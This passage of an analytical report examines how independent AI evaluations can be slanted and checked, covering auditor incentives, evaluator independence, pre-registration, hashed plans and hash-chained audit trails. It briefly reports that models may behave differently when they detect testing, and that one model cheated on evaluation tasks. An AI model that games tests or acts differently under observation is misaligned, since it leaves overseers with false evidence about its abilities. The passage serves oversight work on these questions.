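Backchecks would work for scores. A second team could rerun a sample of an evaluator's tests on the same version of the model, although this would repeat any fault in the method. The sample would have to be larger than in Gujarat. If an auditor falsifies ten readings, a 20% backcheck has an 89% chance of including at least one of them (1 − 0.8¹⁰), but if an evaluator slants three reports a year, the chance is only 49%. To raise it to 90%, the second team would have to check about 54% of the reports, which is affordable because there are so few.

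They would not work for judgements. An engineer can measure a factory chimney again, but nobody can re-measure a judgement such as "the risk is very low", and it may take years to learn whether it was right. Paying evaluators for agreeing with a second team would reward them for guessing what that team thinks. This is a serious gap, because METR's larger objections to Anthropic's February report concerned the reasoning rather than the numbers.

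The reforms in Gujarat did not fix another weakness. Plants under both systems knew when the auditor was coming and could run their filters harder that day. Independent AI evaluators are as exposed to similar problems as any others, because a developer can choose which version of a model to hand over, and a model may behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

### What evaluators promise, and what they can't

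The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of testing organisations, has written a voluntary standard called AEF-1. Under the standard, evaluators should have sufficient access to the model, minimise conflicts of interest, control their own methods and conclusions, and describe both openly. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit that helped develop the standard, has published an account of how it follows AEF-1. It sometimes asks companies to cover the cost of a test, but it refuses any funding that depends on the results and discloses whether it was paid.

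Several of SecureBio's rules deal with slant. It asks for a version of the model without safety filters, so that refusals aren't mistaken for inability. It keeps some tasks entirely private and compares scores on them with scores on the tasks it shares, which can reveal contamination. Developers see a report before publication and may ask SecureBio to remove confidential business information, but they cannot remove an unfavourable finding. If a redaction materially affects the conclusion, SecureBio tells the reader. Where it can, it publishes its own report alongside the developer's, so that the developer can't quote its findings out of context.

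AEF-1 binds the evaluators who adopt it, but the developer still decides when to hand over the model and when to release it. SecureBio, for example, disclosed that it had only four business days with GPT-6 Astra. The disclosure gives readers a reason to distrust a low score, but it didn't get SecureBio more time.

Developers have begun to set out terms of their own. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) lists four conditions that Anthropic says an outside evaluator of the most advanced models must meet: expertise, financial and operational independence, sufficient access, and freedom to publish. The company's own arrangements grant the last two very unevenly. They have three tiers:

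| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First (SecureBio) | Narrow investigations | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | No approval needed; Anthropic can require some redactions |
| Third (METR) | Close to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

METR's terms are far better than they were for its review of the February report, when Anthropic held a veto but didn't use it. The six METR staff still can't see customer data, legally privileged material or the models' architecture. METR is allowed to say publicly whether it thinks Anthropic's redactions were justified.

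SecureBio's position is more awkward because its principles deny developers any say over unfavourable findings, yet it is now reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of Anthropic's August report under terms that require the company's permission to publish. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that SecureBio has already published a pilot review of the previous report, and that Anthropic will consider giving it wider rights after this one. Anthropic may never refuse permission, but until SecureBio can publish without it, a principal can't treat the absence of a critical SecureBio review as reassuring.

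Reuters also reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had earlier sought considerable control over what outside reviewers could publish, out of concern for trade secrets, and that Anthropic had since become more open in negotiations. The concern has some basis, because details of how a company trains a model can be both commercially valuable and relevant to its risks. Experts quoted by Reuters raised the more basic objection that the companies still choose who reviews them. Before the experiment, the plants in Gujarat could also choose who audited them.

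### METR's ties

METR relies on donations and says it discloses any conflict of interest that it can't remove. In *Why donate?*, METR says it can't accept gifts made by employees of frontier AI companies or at their direction. In a forum post presumably written before that rule, Elizabeth Barnes of METR said it was open to gifts from individual employees who weren't senior decision-makers, provided that such gifts made up less than half of its funding.

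METR's funding is probably no longer a threat to its independence. According to METR's *Updates*, it raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, so no developer can threaten its budget. But a developer that took offence could still withdraw other support. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon have given METR access to models and free computing credits, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations.

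AFP reports that David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, and others have questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. Sacks has interests here too, as a venture capitalist who has warned that overzealous testing could slow the release of models. METR's conduct is better evidence of its independence than either side's motives. In November it found that Anthropic's models might already have crossed the company's threshold, which Anthropic can't have welcomed. One such finding doesn't prove that METR would always speak up, but it is hard to explain if METR were simply protecting its access.

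Independent checkers also do little good if there are too few of them. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. Anthropic compares its arrangement with bank supervision, in which regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks. Krell replies that large banks get whole teams of examiners, with rotating staff and decades of established procedure. Bank examiners also work for a regulator that the bank can't dismiss. Krell and the article's other commentators work for security companies, which may benefit if companies buy more outside testing, but his point that six people can't read an entire company's output is still sound.

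### Accenture's two roles

Anthropic announced in *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (18 September 2026) that Accenture would help evaluate its models from inside the company. Faculty, Accenture's AI business, will try to make the models misbehave, assess whether they act as intended and test their safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic says embedded evaluators can watch a model develop during training and speak directly to employees, but it acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what they should see or how they should report it.

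Anthropic will pay Accenture directly for its work, and the two companies were already in business together. In an earlier announcement, Anthropic described a multi-year partnership in which about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on Claude. Accenture set up a business group dedicated to Anthropic's products, and the two companies agreed to sell a joint service to heads of corporate IT and to develop products for banks, hospitals and governments. Accenture therefore earns money when its clients trust Claude, which gives it an interest in evaluations that find Claude very capable at office work and not especially dangerous.

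On the day of the September announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter on embedded evaluators. According to AFP, their minimum conditions are that evaluators are not owned or governed by frontier AI companies, have no other significant commercial business with them, and accept no payment that depends on their findings. Accenture plainly fails the condition on other business, though nothing suggests that its pay depends on what it finds.

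Research on credit ratings suggests that this condition matters. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. Their ratings differed more where the agency paid by the companies plausibly had more business at stake. An agency can slant its ratings without anyone telling it to. Duflo and colleagues also cite psychologists who argue that auditors can't stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. That would count against embedding anyone, including METR, although the experiment in Gujarat shows that better incentives can change what auditors report.

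There is still a case for Accenture. Anthropic argues that the firm understands how businesses use AI, and a large consultancy can supply many more evaluators than a non-profit. A checker with a conflict of interest may also find plenty of faults that its client wants to fix, but it is harder to trust on faults that would delay a release or frighten customers.

### How much softening can a reader tolerate?

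A board can learn something from a pass that a developer might have dictated, and the same reasoning applies to a checker who isn't fully independent. Suppose that 70% of models are safe and that a checker can always tell which ones, but reports some share *s* of the unsafe ones as safe in order to keep the client happy. The checker never calls a safe model unsafe. After a reassuring verdict, the probability that the model really is safe is

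0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3 × *s*)

| Share of bad findings that the checker softens (*s*) | Confidence after a reassuring verdict |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
| One quarter | 90% |
| One half | 82% |
| All | 70% |

A board that requires 90% confidence can accept a checker that softens up to about a quarter of its bad findings. If the checker softens half of them, the board should want more evidence before approving anything.

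An alarming verdict, by contrast, is always right in this example, however compromised the checker is, because the checker had every reason to avoid giving it. If Accenture reports that a Claude model is dangerous, a minister should take that more seriously than the same report from a rival of Anthropic. If the checker gains from alarm, as a firm that sells protection against AI attacks does, its reassuring verdicts are the more believable ones.

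Nobody knows *s* for any AI evaluator. Backchecks could estimate it for scores. For judgements, a principal has to guess it from the terms of the contract, and should then check whether the decision changes between a low guess and a high one.

### When the checker is the government

Government testers don't depend on a developer's fees, but they answer to politicians who have a stake in the results. In June 2026 Trump administration officials told CAISI, the testing centre that had evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro that spring, to stop publishing its assessments of models. Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, which carries a Wall Street Journal report, says the halt was to last while the administration implemented a new executive order. The order gave security a larger role in evaluating models after systems capable of cyberattacks appeared.

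According to a letter published by Senator Budd's office (2026), the order requires the Treasury secretary and the heads of two security agencies to develop a classified process for measuring the hacking ability of advanced models. The director of the National Security Agency, one of the two agencies, decides when to share the assessments with developers and researchers.

Security is a good reason to withhold the details of an attack, but a weaker reason to withhold comparisons of ordinary scores. Some officials saw the halt as part of a struggle over who would control testing. Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, was among those who gave the instruction to halt, and people familiar with the matter told the Journal that some colleagues thought he and his allies wanted more say over evaluations. OpenAI, which argued for preserving the centre's power, isn't neutral either, because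 it has worked with CAISI since the Biden administration.

Halting all publication withholds reassuring and alarming results alike, so it isn't selective reporting. The published record could become slanted if officials later release assessments one at a time and cite security for withholding the others. A published list of every model tested would at least let readers see how many results were missing.

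The centre has since moved closer to the White House. It is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. In October, CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relayed a report that three of its senior officials would move there and answer to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, who directs science and technology policy. AP reported in November, citing two anonymous former officials, that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. The White House didn't respond to specific questions. CAISSI still had no permanent director. The first person to hold the post in 2026 had lasted only days, and his replacement only a few months.

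Critics told AP that officials might alter or mute findings to please the industry. Others thought that closeness to the president might raise the centre's profile and increase its small budget of $10 million a year. AP doesn't report that anyone has changed a result. But the administration has promised to preserve American leadership in AI, and an office with that aim can now see the centre's findings, which the centre no longer publishes. A reassuring statement from CAISSI about an American model therefore deserves less weight than it would have when the centre published its evidence.

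CAISI's work on Chinese models raises the opposite worry. Its September 2025 evaluation of DeepSeek reported shortcomings and security risks. Senator Ted Budd, asking in June for the centre to be allowed to publish again, praised such work for helping American businesses "avoid unsafe Chinese platforms". Budd may be right about the risks, but a tester whose political supporters value it for exposing a rival's faults has a reason to look harder for those faults than for similar ones at home. If it also published only its findings on foreign models, its reports as a group would be slanted even if each one were accurate.

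The remedy is to choose the tests in advance and run the same ones on both countries' models, as CAISI did with DeepSeek V4 Pro. That gives a sceptical reader more reason to trust the comparison than any assurance about the centre's motives could.

### Grades of assurance

Reports rarely tell a principal how much the checker had to take on trust. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, propose that every audit of an AI company should carry a grade for this. They describe four *AI Assurance Levels*, or AALs:

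- AAL-1 is the best of existing practice as of January 2026. The auditor relies heavily on what the company supplies and can mainly speak about a particular system.
- AAL-2 gives the auditor more unpublished information, depends less on the company's statements and looks at risks across the whole company.
- AAL-3 takes still fewer of the company's claims for granted.
- AAL-4 would let an auditor rule out deception by the company on any point that matters.

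Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as a baseline for advanced AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They consider the top two levels technically and organisationally out of reach for now. METR's review of the February report, in which it saw only summaries of Anthropic's messages to staff, looks like AAL-1. Its current access to Anthropic seems closer to AAL-2, though METR hasn't claimed either level.

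The grades would help a minister interpret a favourable audit. At AAL-1, an auditor can find that the evidence supports the company's conclusion, but only by assuming that the company supplied that evidence honestly and completely, which the auditor can't confirm. Most executive summaries would leave out that assumption, but a grade on the first page is harder to omit.

A high grade wouldn't make an auditor independent, so Brundage and colleagues add separate safeguards. Auditors would have to disclose their financial relationships. Standard terms would stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and people would have to wait before moving between AI companies and audit firms. Brundage and colleagues also call urgently for ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. Boards would receive the full report even when the public got a redacted one,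 and a finding would expire once the conditions it was based on had changed.

The proposal includes an "auditor of auditors", modelled on the body that a 2002 law created to oversee the auditors of American public companies. That body decides who may carry out audits, investigates auditors and sets fines. Duflo and colleagues point out that the law still let companies choose and pay their own auditors. It also did not require them to change auditors periodically, although three former chairmen of the US Securities and Exchange Commission had testified in favour of such a rule.

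Many of the people behind the proposal have a stake in it. The paper's contributors include staff of METR and Apollo Research, which evaluate AI models, and of UL Solutions and the AI Underwriting Company, which could gain business if audits became routine. The lead author works for AVERI, an institute that promotes such audits. According to the paper, contributors don't necessarily endorse every claim. Their stake is a reason to be careful with the claim that AI needs a large auditing industry, but it has little bearing on whether the four levels are a useful way to describe an audit.

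### What the rules ask of auditors

Existing rules are much looser. Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. The Associated Press reported at the time that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary, and AP wrote in November that the administration still hadn't said how it would monitor the companies. A company could meet the external auditor commitment by choosing and paying the firm itself and giving it a week to do the audit.

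The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is more specific. Signing is voluntary, but companies that sign commit to having qualified, independent outsiders test models that could pose large-scale risks. They can skip the outside test if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if they searched early and found no qualified evaluator. In the second case, they must account for the extra uncertainty when they judge the risk. This rule is sensible because it treats a missing check as a reason for caution. But the developer still appoints the evaluator, so a reputation for leniency would be as valuable to an AI evaluator as it was to an auditor in Gujarat.

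## What can pre-registration detect?

In *pre-registration*, testers write a dated plan, before anyone knows the results, that states which tests they will run and how they will interpret the results. A reader can then compare the finished report with the plan and look for tests the testers dropped or rules they changed. Without such a plan, an independent checker who arrives after the tests may never learn what the testers first intended to do.

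Comparing a report with its pre-registered plan can't expose a slant in the plan itself. If testers register a poor harness and a tiny computing budget, and then do exactly what they said, the report will match the plan perfectly even though the score is misleadingly low.

### What goes into the plan

A plan for a capability evaluation should settle the choices that could otherwise depend on the results:

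- every test the testers will run
- the version of the model, and whether its safeguards will be on
- the elicitation budget, meaning the staff time, the computing and the number of prompts and harnesses they will try
- the number of attempts at each task, and how these combine into a score
- what they will do with runs that crash, and with refusals and cheating
- the main outcome, which is the one result the summary must lead with
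- the conclusion that each possible result would support

Developers seem to find the last item hardest, and none of the three reports that Reed and colleagues graded had a concrete version. An entry could be as short as "30% or more means the model needs stronger safeguards, under 15% is reassuring, and anything between is inconclusive". The middle band allows for chance, since with 50 tasks the 95% margin of error on a score near 30% is about 13 points either way.

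Testers who register a rule can still report alternative estimates. METR already had a rule for handling cheating when it tested GPT-5.6 Sol, so nobody could fairly accuse it of choosing its standard estimate for the impression it would give, and it could still publish the other two estimates.

The testers store the plan somewhere they can't alter it, then run the tests. In the report they list every departure from the plan, with the date, the reason and whether they had seen any results by then. Many departures are sensible, and readers can judge the ones that are declared.

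### Comparing the plan with the report

Here is an invented evaluation of a model's hacking ability, using 50 intrusion tasks:

| | Plan, lodged on 1 March | Report, published on 20 April |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | Network intrusion, finding software flaws, tricking staff by email | Network intrusion, finding software flaws |
| Attempts | Four per task | Four per task |
| Tasks on which the software crashed | Leave out | Count as failures |
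| Main outcome | Intrusion tasks solved in at least one of four attempts | Average success rate per attempt |
| Conclusion | 30% or more calls for stronger safeguards | "At 21%, the model is below the level of concern" |

Somebody who read only the report would find nothing wrong with it. Comparing the report with the plan shows that the testers dropped the email test, changed how they treat crashes and replaced the main outcome.

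The comparison shows readers which missing numbers to ask for. Suppose the testers reply that the software crashed on 5 tasks, and that the model solved 18 of the other 45 at least once. The registered result is then 40%, well above the line. Counting the crashed tasks as failures lowers it only to 36%, so the new main outcome accounts for most of the difference between the registered and reported results. The testers may have an innocent explanation for the email test, such as leaked questions, but they should have given it.

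Testers can report a reassuring result much more often if they choose their measure after seeing the results. Suppose there are five reasonable measures of danger, each with an even chance of falling below the threshold, independently of the others. Testers who choose afterwards can find a reassuring measure 97% of the time (1 − 0.5⁵), while testers who registered one measure in advance will get a reassuring result half the time. Real measures overlap, so the true advantage is smaller.

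### Dating a secret plan

Publishing a plan can do harm by revealing a dangerous biological task or giving the developer time to prepare its model for the test. Testers can avoid this by publishing a *cryptographic hash* of the plan instead, a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a document. Nobody can work backwards from the hash to the document. The same document always gives the same hash, but a tiny change produces a completely different one. SHA-256, a widely used method, turns "hello" into a 64-character string that begins 2cf24dba, and "Hello" into one that begins 185f8db3.

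The testers write the plan, calculate its hash and publish only the hash, in a public register or an email to a regulator. After the tests, they release the plan, and anyone can recalculate the hash and compare it with the published one. A match shows that the plan is at least as old as the hash, because no known method can find a different document with the same hash in a practical amount of time. If the plan must stay secret permanently, the testers can show it to an official with clearance, who runs the same check.

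Before hashing the plan, the testers should add a long random string to it. Otherwise an outsider who knows the standard form could guess the contents. If the form has eight choices with two options each, the outsider can use a computer to hash all 256 versions in a moment and find the one that matches the published hash.

Hashing leaves two loopholes. A tester could register hashes of ten different plans and later reveal only the one that suits the results, so the register should show how many hashes each tester has filed for an evaluation, and the tester should have to reveal the plan behind each one. A tester could also get the results first and register a plan afterwards, because the registration date proves only that the plan is older than the report. An outside evaluator can rule this out by registering before the developer grants access to the model. A developer that tests its own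 model already has access, so only records of the actual runs would show whether the plan came before the results.

### What happened in medicine and psychology

Medicine has the longest experience with registers. To win approval for a new drug, American drug companies must report all their mid- and late-stage trials to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which sees each trial's plan before the trial begins. The best-known evidence comes from *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy* (2008), by Erick Turner and colleagues, which searched medical journals for 74 trials of 12 antidepressants recorded in the FDA's files.

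The FDA judged 38 of the trials positive, and journals published 37 of those, according to NEJM Clinician. Of the 36 trials with negative or questionable results, only 14 reached a journal. Medical Xpress (2008) reports that 33 of these 36 either went unpublished or appeared as if they were positive. A doctor who read the journals would therefore have thought that 94% of the trials had succeeded, when the FDA's figure was 51%.

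This is strong evidence of slant, because both sets of records cover the same trials and the difference has a clear direction. It shows what someone with a complete list of trials and their original outcomes can find, but it doesn't measure the effect of registration.

Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated the exercise with 30 trials of four newer antidepressants. Journals had accurately reported 47% of the negative trials, up from 11% for the older drugs. They had exaggerated the average effect by 0.05 standard deviations, down from 0.10, and the exaggeration disappeared when Turner and colleagues counted only the doses that the FDA had clearly approved. In between, American law and the main medical journals had begun to require registration, but a before-and-after comparison cannot by itself show that registration caused the improvement. Turner and colleagues think the new rules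 played a major part, but accept that lawsuits and bad publicity might have brought much of the improvement anyway.

One case in the update involved choices similar to those AI testers face. Two trials of the drug desvenlafaxine had each failed. The company published them as a single pooled paper and changed how it handled patients who dropped out, and the combined result became statistically significant. When Turner and colleagues pooled the same two trials using the original method, the result was not statistically significant.

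*Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) found a larger change. It examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 (57%) showed a significant benefit on the main outcome, compared with 2 of the 25 (8%) published from 2000 onwards.

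The researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication and none of the earlier ones. Registration is therefore a plausible explanation for the difference between the two groups, but its effect can't be separated from that of anything else that changed around 2000. Ordinary heart care had improved, for example, which left new drugs less room to help. The institute had also become more involved in running its trials. Kaplan and Irvin say that their design can't show causation.

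One clue to how registration might have worked is that 12 of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on a heart-related measure other than the main outcome. Without a registered main outcome, the researchers could have presented that measure as their main result, and the later trials might have looked about as successful as the earlier ones.

In psychology, some journals offer *registered reports*, in which reviewers assess the plan and the journal decides whether to publish before anyone has results. *An Excess of Positive Results* (Scheel, Schijen and Lakens, 2021) compared 71 of these with a random sample of 152 ordinary papers. The results supported the first hypothesis in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports. The two groups were not matched, and researchers may choose registered reports to test unlikely hypotheses or repeat studies with doubtful findings,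 which would fail more often anyway. Scheel and colleagues say that less selective publishing and fewer false positives plausibly contributed to the gap, and the data don't support a stronger conclusion.

A closer comparison was less encouraging. It paired 193 psychology studies that had ordinary pre-registration, without a journal's advance promise to publish, with 193 unregistered studies on similar topics. The share of positive results was 69% in the pre-registered studies and 68% in the unregistered ones. The pre-registered studies were better in other ways, such as having a median of 216 participants against 116. The pairing matched topics but not the researchers' habits, so this comparison is also weak evidence about cause. Still, it suggests that a dated plan achieves little by itself, and that the journal's commitment to publish whatever the result may account for much of the gap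 that Scheel and colleagues found. For AI, the equivalent would be a contract that requires an evaluator to publish its main outcome whether or not the developer likes it.

### What a register finds when somebody reads it

In *COMPare*, Goldacre, Drysdale and colleagues (2019) checked whether researchers kept to their registered plans. They took all 67 trials that five leading medical journals published over six weeks in late 2015 and compared each report with the plan made before the trial began. All five journals had endorsed a standard that requires authors to report every planned outcome and declare any change. Goldacre and colleagues counted a declared change as correct reporting.

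Even so, 58 of the 67 trials had undeclared discrepancies. The authors correctly reported 76% of the planned main outcomes and 55% of the secondary ones, and added 365 new outcomes without saying so. The checkers know of only two errors among the 756 discrepancies they recorded.

A discrepancy isn't necessarily a slant, since some of the changes may have made a treatment look worse. Goldacre and colleagues did not judge anyone's motives. They cite an earlier review in which outcome switching favoured statistically significant results in about half of the trials where researchers could check. The reviewers thought this was probably an underestimate, because they often couldn't see everything the trials had measured.

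Psychologists also depart from their plans. *Selective Hypothesis Reporting in Psychology* compared 459 pre-registrations with the articles that followed, and found that 52% of the studies left out at least one planned hypothesis, 57% added one and 18% changed the direction of a prediction. Van den Akker, Bakker and colleagues examined 300 pre-registered psychology studies and found that researchers departed from their plans mainly in how they collected data, which statistical models they used and which participants they excluded. The counterparts in a capability evaluation are elicitation, scoring and the treatment of failed runs, so a checker with little time should probably start there.

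### A registered trial of AI help in the laboratory

The largest published trial of whether AI helps beginners with biology was pre-registered, and it gave two results that point in different directions. For *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked alone on five tasks that used harmless materials and together resembled making a virus from its known genetic sequence. One group had the internet, and the other also had the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with their safety filters off.

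The registered main outcome was completing all three core tasks, which were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. In the group with AI, 4 of 77 people (5.2%) completed all three, compared with 5 of 76 (6.6%) in the group without it.

Too few people succeeded for the main outcome to be very informative. The 95% interval is consistent with AI multiplying the chance of success by anything from about 0.25 to 2.6. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. At the rates they observed, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

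They therefore ran a further, unplanned analysis that pooled the evidence from all five tasks. They estimated that AI makes a beginner about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. The plausible range is 0.74 to 2.62, which includes 1, or no effect, and they put the probability of some benefit at about 86%. People with AI also tended to get further through the steps of each task, even when they did not finish.

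An adviser could truthfully tell a minister, "In the largest trial so far, beginners with AI did no better than beginners without it." Another could truthfully say, "The largest trial so far estimates that AI makes beginners 40% more likely to succeed at laboratory tasks." The first minister would conclude that AI gives no help, which nine successes among 153 people can't establish. The second would take an uncertain estimate, from an analysis chosen after the data were in, for the trial's finding. A fair summary needs both figures:

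> Beginners with AI models from mid-2025 completed the full sequence about as often as beginners without them (4 of 77 versus 5 of 76), but so few people succeeded that the trial could easily have missed a real benefit. An unplanned analysis suggests that AI makes success at a single task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.7 to 2.6.

The registration tells a reader which result comes first. Hong and colleagues lodged the basic plan before participants began and a detailed statistical plan during the study, before the investigators and analysts learned who had been in which group. They label the 1.4 estimate as post hoc. They also declare several changes:

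- They replaced the registered statistical test with one better suited to small numbers of successes.
- They lowered the amount of virus that counted as success to a fifth of the original figure, because the supplied materials made the original too demanding.
- On the second day, they added an easier standard in the pipetting exercise so that more people could move on to the main tasks.

The researchers lowered the bar for virus production after the laboratory work had ended but before they knew who had used AI, so they could not have chosen the change to favour either group. An independent statistician assigned people to groups using a public source of random numbers at a time fixed in the registration, so nobody could repeat the draw until it gave a convenient split.

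Registration also helps with a possible conflict of interest. The Frontier Model Forum, which represents large AI developers, helped to pay for the trial and had a seat on the advisory board that authorised publication. Its members might prefer a finding that AI gives beginners little help. Hong and colleagues say that funders had no authority over the design, and the dated plan supports them on the most important point by showing that nobody chose the main outcome after seeing its disappointing result. If the board had blocked publication, the registration would still have shown outsiders that the trial existed.

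### Thresholds that can move

Developers' safety frameworks resemble registered plans because they state in advance which safeguards a model with a certain ability will need. But they usually describe the ability in words and leave the choice of tests and passing scores until later. For example, OpenAI's Critical threshold for hacking depends on what counts as a "hardened" target, so it can fit several conclusions.

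The company that writes a framework can also rewrite it. In February 2026 Anthropic replaced its framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, with a new version. Transformer reported at the time that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development when it lacked adequate safeguards, and that it no longer promises to pause if it lacks a significant lead over a competitor. A threshold commits a developer to a definition of what counts as dangerous and to a response, and dropping the pledge weakened the second commitment. A later report could apply the definition honestly, but a minister who remembered the old policy would still expect the wrong response from the company.

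A revision can also be an improvement, and Anthropic's August rewrite of its threshold for automated research seems to have been one. METR thought the company's models might already have met the new definition, and a company looking for an easy standard would be unlikely to have chosen that definition.

Hong and colleagues changed their bar without knowing who would benefit, but a developer revising its thresholds usually knows how its latest models score. Even if the revision is well argued, readers are left wondering whether the developer came up with the argument before or after it saw the scores.

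A developer can remove most of that doubt by applying both versions of the threshold to any model it has already begun to test. Suppose the threshold was 30% when testing started, the developer raised it to 40% a month later, and the model scored 34%. The developer should report that the model scored above the threshold in force when testing began and below the current one. It should also keep the old text public, give the date and reason for the change, and disclose which results it had seen by then. With those records, readers can still check results against a revisable threshold, but the threshold doesn't bind the developer to act.

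### Surprises, stale plans and unread registers

Evaluators who pre-register a plan can still follow up on what they notice, though many worry that they couldn't. They have to say which findings they went looking for and which they came across. Room to explore matters because some of the most important findings about AI models are surprises. For example, METR could not have listed in advance every way that GPT-5.6 Sol would find to cheat.

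For some surprising results, it hardly matters whether the test was planned. A model that breaks into a hardened system during an unplanned session has shown that it can. A plan matters much more for claims about how often a model succeeds, whether it has improved, or whether it lacks an ability, because those claims depend on everything the testers tried. Most reassuring claims are of this kind. When exploration suggests a new ability but leaves its size uncertain, the testers can register a second test and run it on new tasks.

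Plans also go out of date. A developer may replace the model halfway through, or the tasks may turn out far too hard, as they did for Hong and colleagues. Testers can write rules for some of these problems in advance, such as "if more than a tenth of the runs crash, we will fix the software and repeat all of them". They can file a dated amendment for anything they did not foresee. Time is a harder problem, because an evaluator with only a few days' access to a model can't spend one of them writing a plan. It could register a standard plan once and add a single page for each new model.

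The most serious objection in practice is that nobody may compare the plan with the report. Medicine already had registers, laws and journal policies when Goldacre and colleagues found discrepancies in 58 trials, 87% of those they checked. They sent the journals a correction letter about each one, and the journals published 23 of the letters. The *New England Journal of Medicine* and the *Journal of the American Medical Association* rejected every letter they received. AI has even less of a routine for comparing plans with reports. *Evaluation Cards* lists pre-registration as good practice, but its cards draw on what testers publish and leave commitments made before a run to separate registration systems. A dropped test would therefore not appear on a card unless somebody had linked the plan.

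Checking takes little time. Goldacre and colleagues took one to seven hours to check each trial. If a government receives 20 important capability reports a year and each takes the full seven hours, checking them all would take 140 hours, or about a month for one person. For a board that sees three or four reports a year, the work would take less than a week. The board could ask somebody outside the evaluation team to do it and to put the table of differences on the page before the summary.

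## What can an audit trail show?

Comparing a plan with a report can show a board that the testers replaced their main outcome. To learn who replaced it, when, and what results they had seen by then, a checker needs records from the weeks in between. An *audit trail* is a set of such records, full enough for a checker to trace any statement in the report back to its evidence. A usable one contains:

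- every run that anybody started, including those that crashed or that the testers abandoned
- the model version, prompts, harness, settings and full transcript of each run
- every run the testers left out of the score, with the reason, the date and the name of whoever decided
- the calculations that turned transcripts into scores
- every draft of the report and its summary, with the author of each change

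The recommendations that government testers agreed on in Seoul cover much of the first two items. The drafts also matter, because a claim can change long after testing ends.

### Tracing one sentence

Suppose a board reads, "Unaided, the model cannot yet break into networks reliably." A checker follows this invented sentence back through the trail:

| Date | Record | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| 8 April | List of runs | 60 simulated networks, one run each: 12 successes, 42 failures, 6 crashes |
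| 9 April | Exclusions, by the lead tester | The 6 crashes, and 4 successes that used a password left in the setup by mistake |
| 10 April | Score | 8 of 50 (16%) |
| 16 April | Summary, first draft, by the lead tester | "Unaided, the model broke into about one network in six." |
| 17 April | Summary, second draft, by a policy officer | "Unaided, the model cannot yet break into networks reliably." Comment: "No figures on page one, please." |

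The claim changed on 17 April. Both versions are true, but only the first would worry a director. At a 16% success rate, an attacker who tried ten such networks would get into at least one about 83% of the time. In a comment, the policy officer gave a harmless reason for the change. The checker can't tell whether it was the real reason, but knows whom to ask about it.

The trail also shows an earlier decision to exclude four successes. With them, the score would have been 12 of 54, or 22%. The exclusion is defensible because finding a stray password is a poor measure of hacking skill. But the checker should ask whether the testers also searched the 42 failures for setup faults that had made the task harder.

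Tracing is faster if the testers link the records as they work. *AuditWeave* (2026) describes software that links each conclusion to the calculation behind it and each calculation to its source file.

### What a hash chain protects

A trail is worth little if its owner can quietly edit it later. The usual protection is a *hash chain*, built from the same short codes that testers can use to date a secret plan. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a working version:

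1. The software writes the first entry and attaches a fixed word, "GENESIS", in place of a previous hash.
2. It calculates a hash of the entry and that word together, and stores it with the entry.
3. It attaches this hash to the second entry, calculates a new hash of the two together, and stores that.
4. It repeats the third step for every later entry.

With invented hashes of four characters, three entries could look like this:

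| Entry | Previous hash | Own hash |
|---|---|---|
| Run 1: failed | GENESIS | 7c1e |
| Run 2: succeeded | 7c1e | b20d |
| Run 3: failed | b20d | 49fa |

If somebody later changes "succeeded" to "failed", the second entry no longer produces b20d. A checker who recalculates the chain will find the mismatch and the entry where it starts. If the person also replaces b20d with the new hash, the third entry no longer matches.

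Anyone who controls the whole file could alter an entry, recalculate every later hash, and quickly produce a consistent false chain. The testers therefore need to send the latest hash, here 49fa, to an outsider at regular intervals. A rewritten chain would end in a different hash from the one the outsider holds.

These checks cannot reveal a run that nobody recorded. If the testers ran the model a fourth time and recorded nothing, the three entries would still fit together and the outsider's copy would still match. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026), which describes a hash-chained recorder for AI agents, lists completeness as a non-goal.

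Dai, Yang and colleagues (2026) showed in *Hearsay* that a false record can pass hash-chain verification. They gave a harness a hash chain over its own record and made it write falsely. In 14 runs it omitted the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. The chain passed verification all 28 times.

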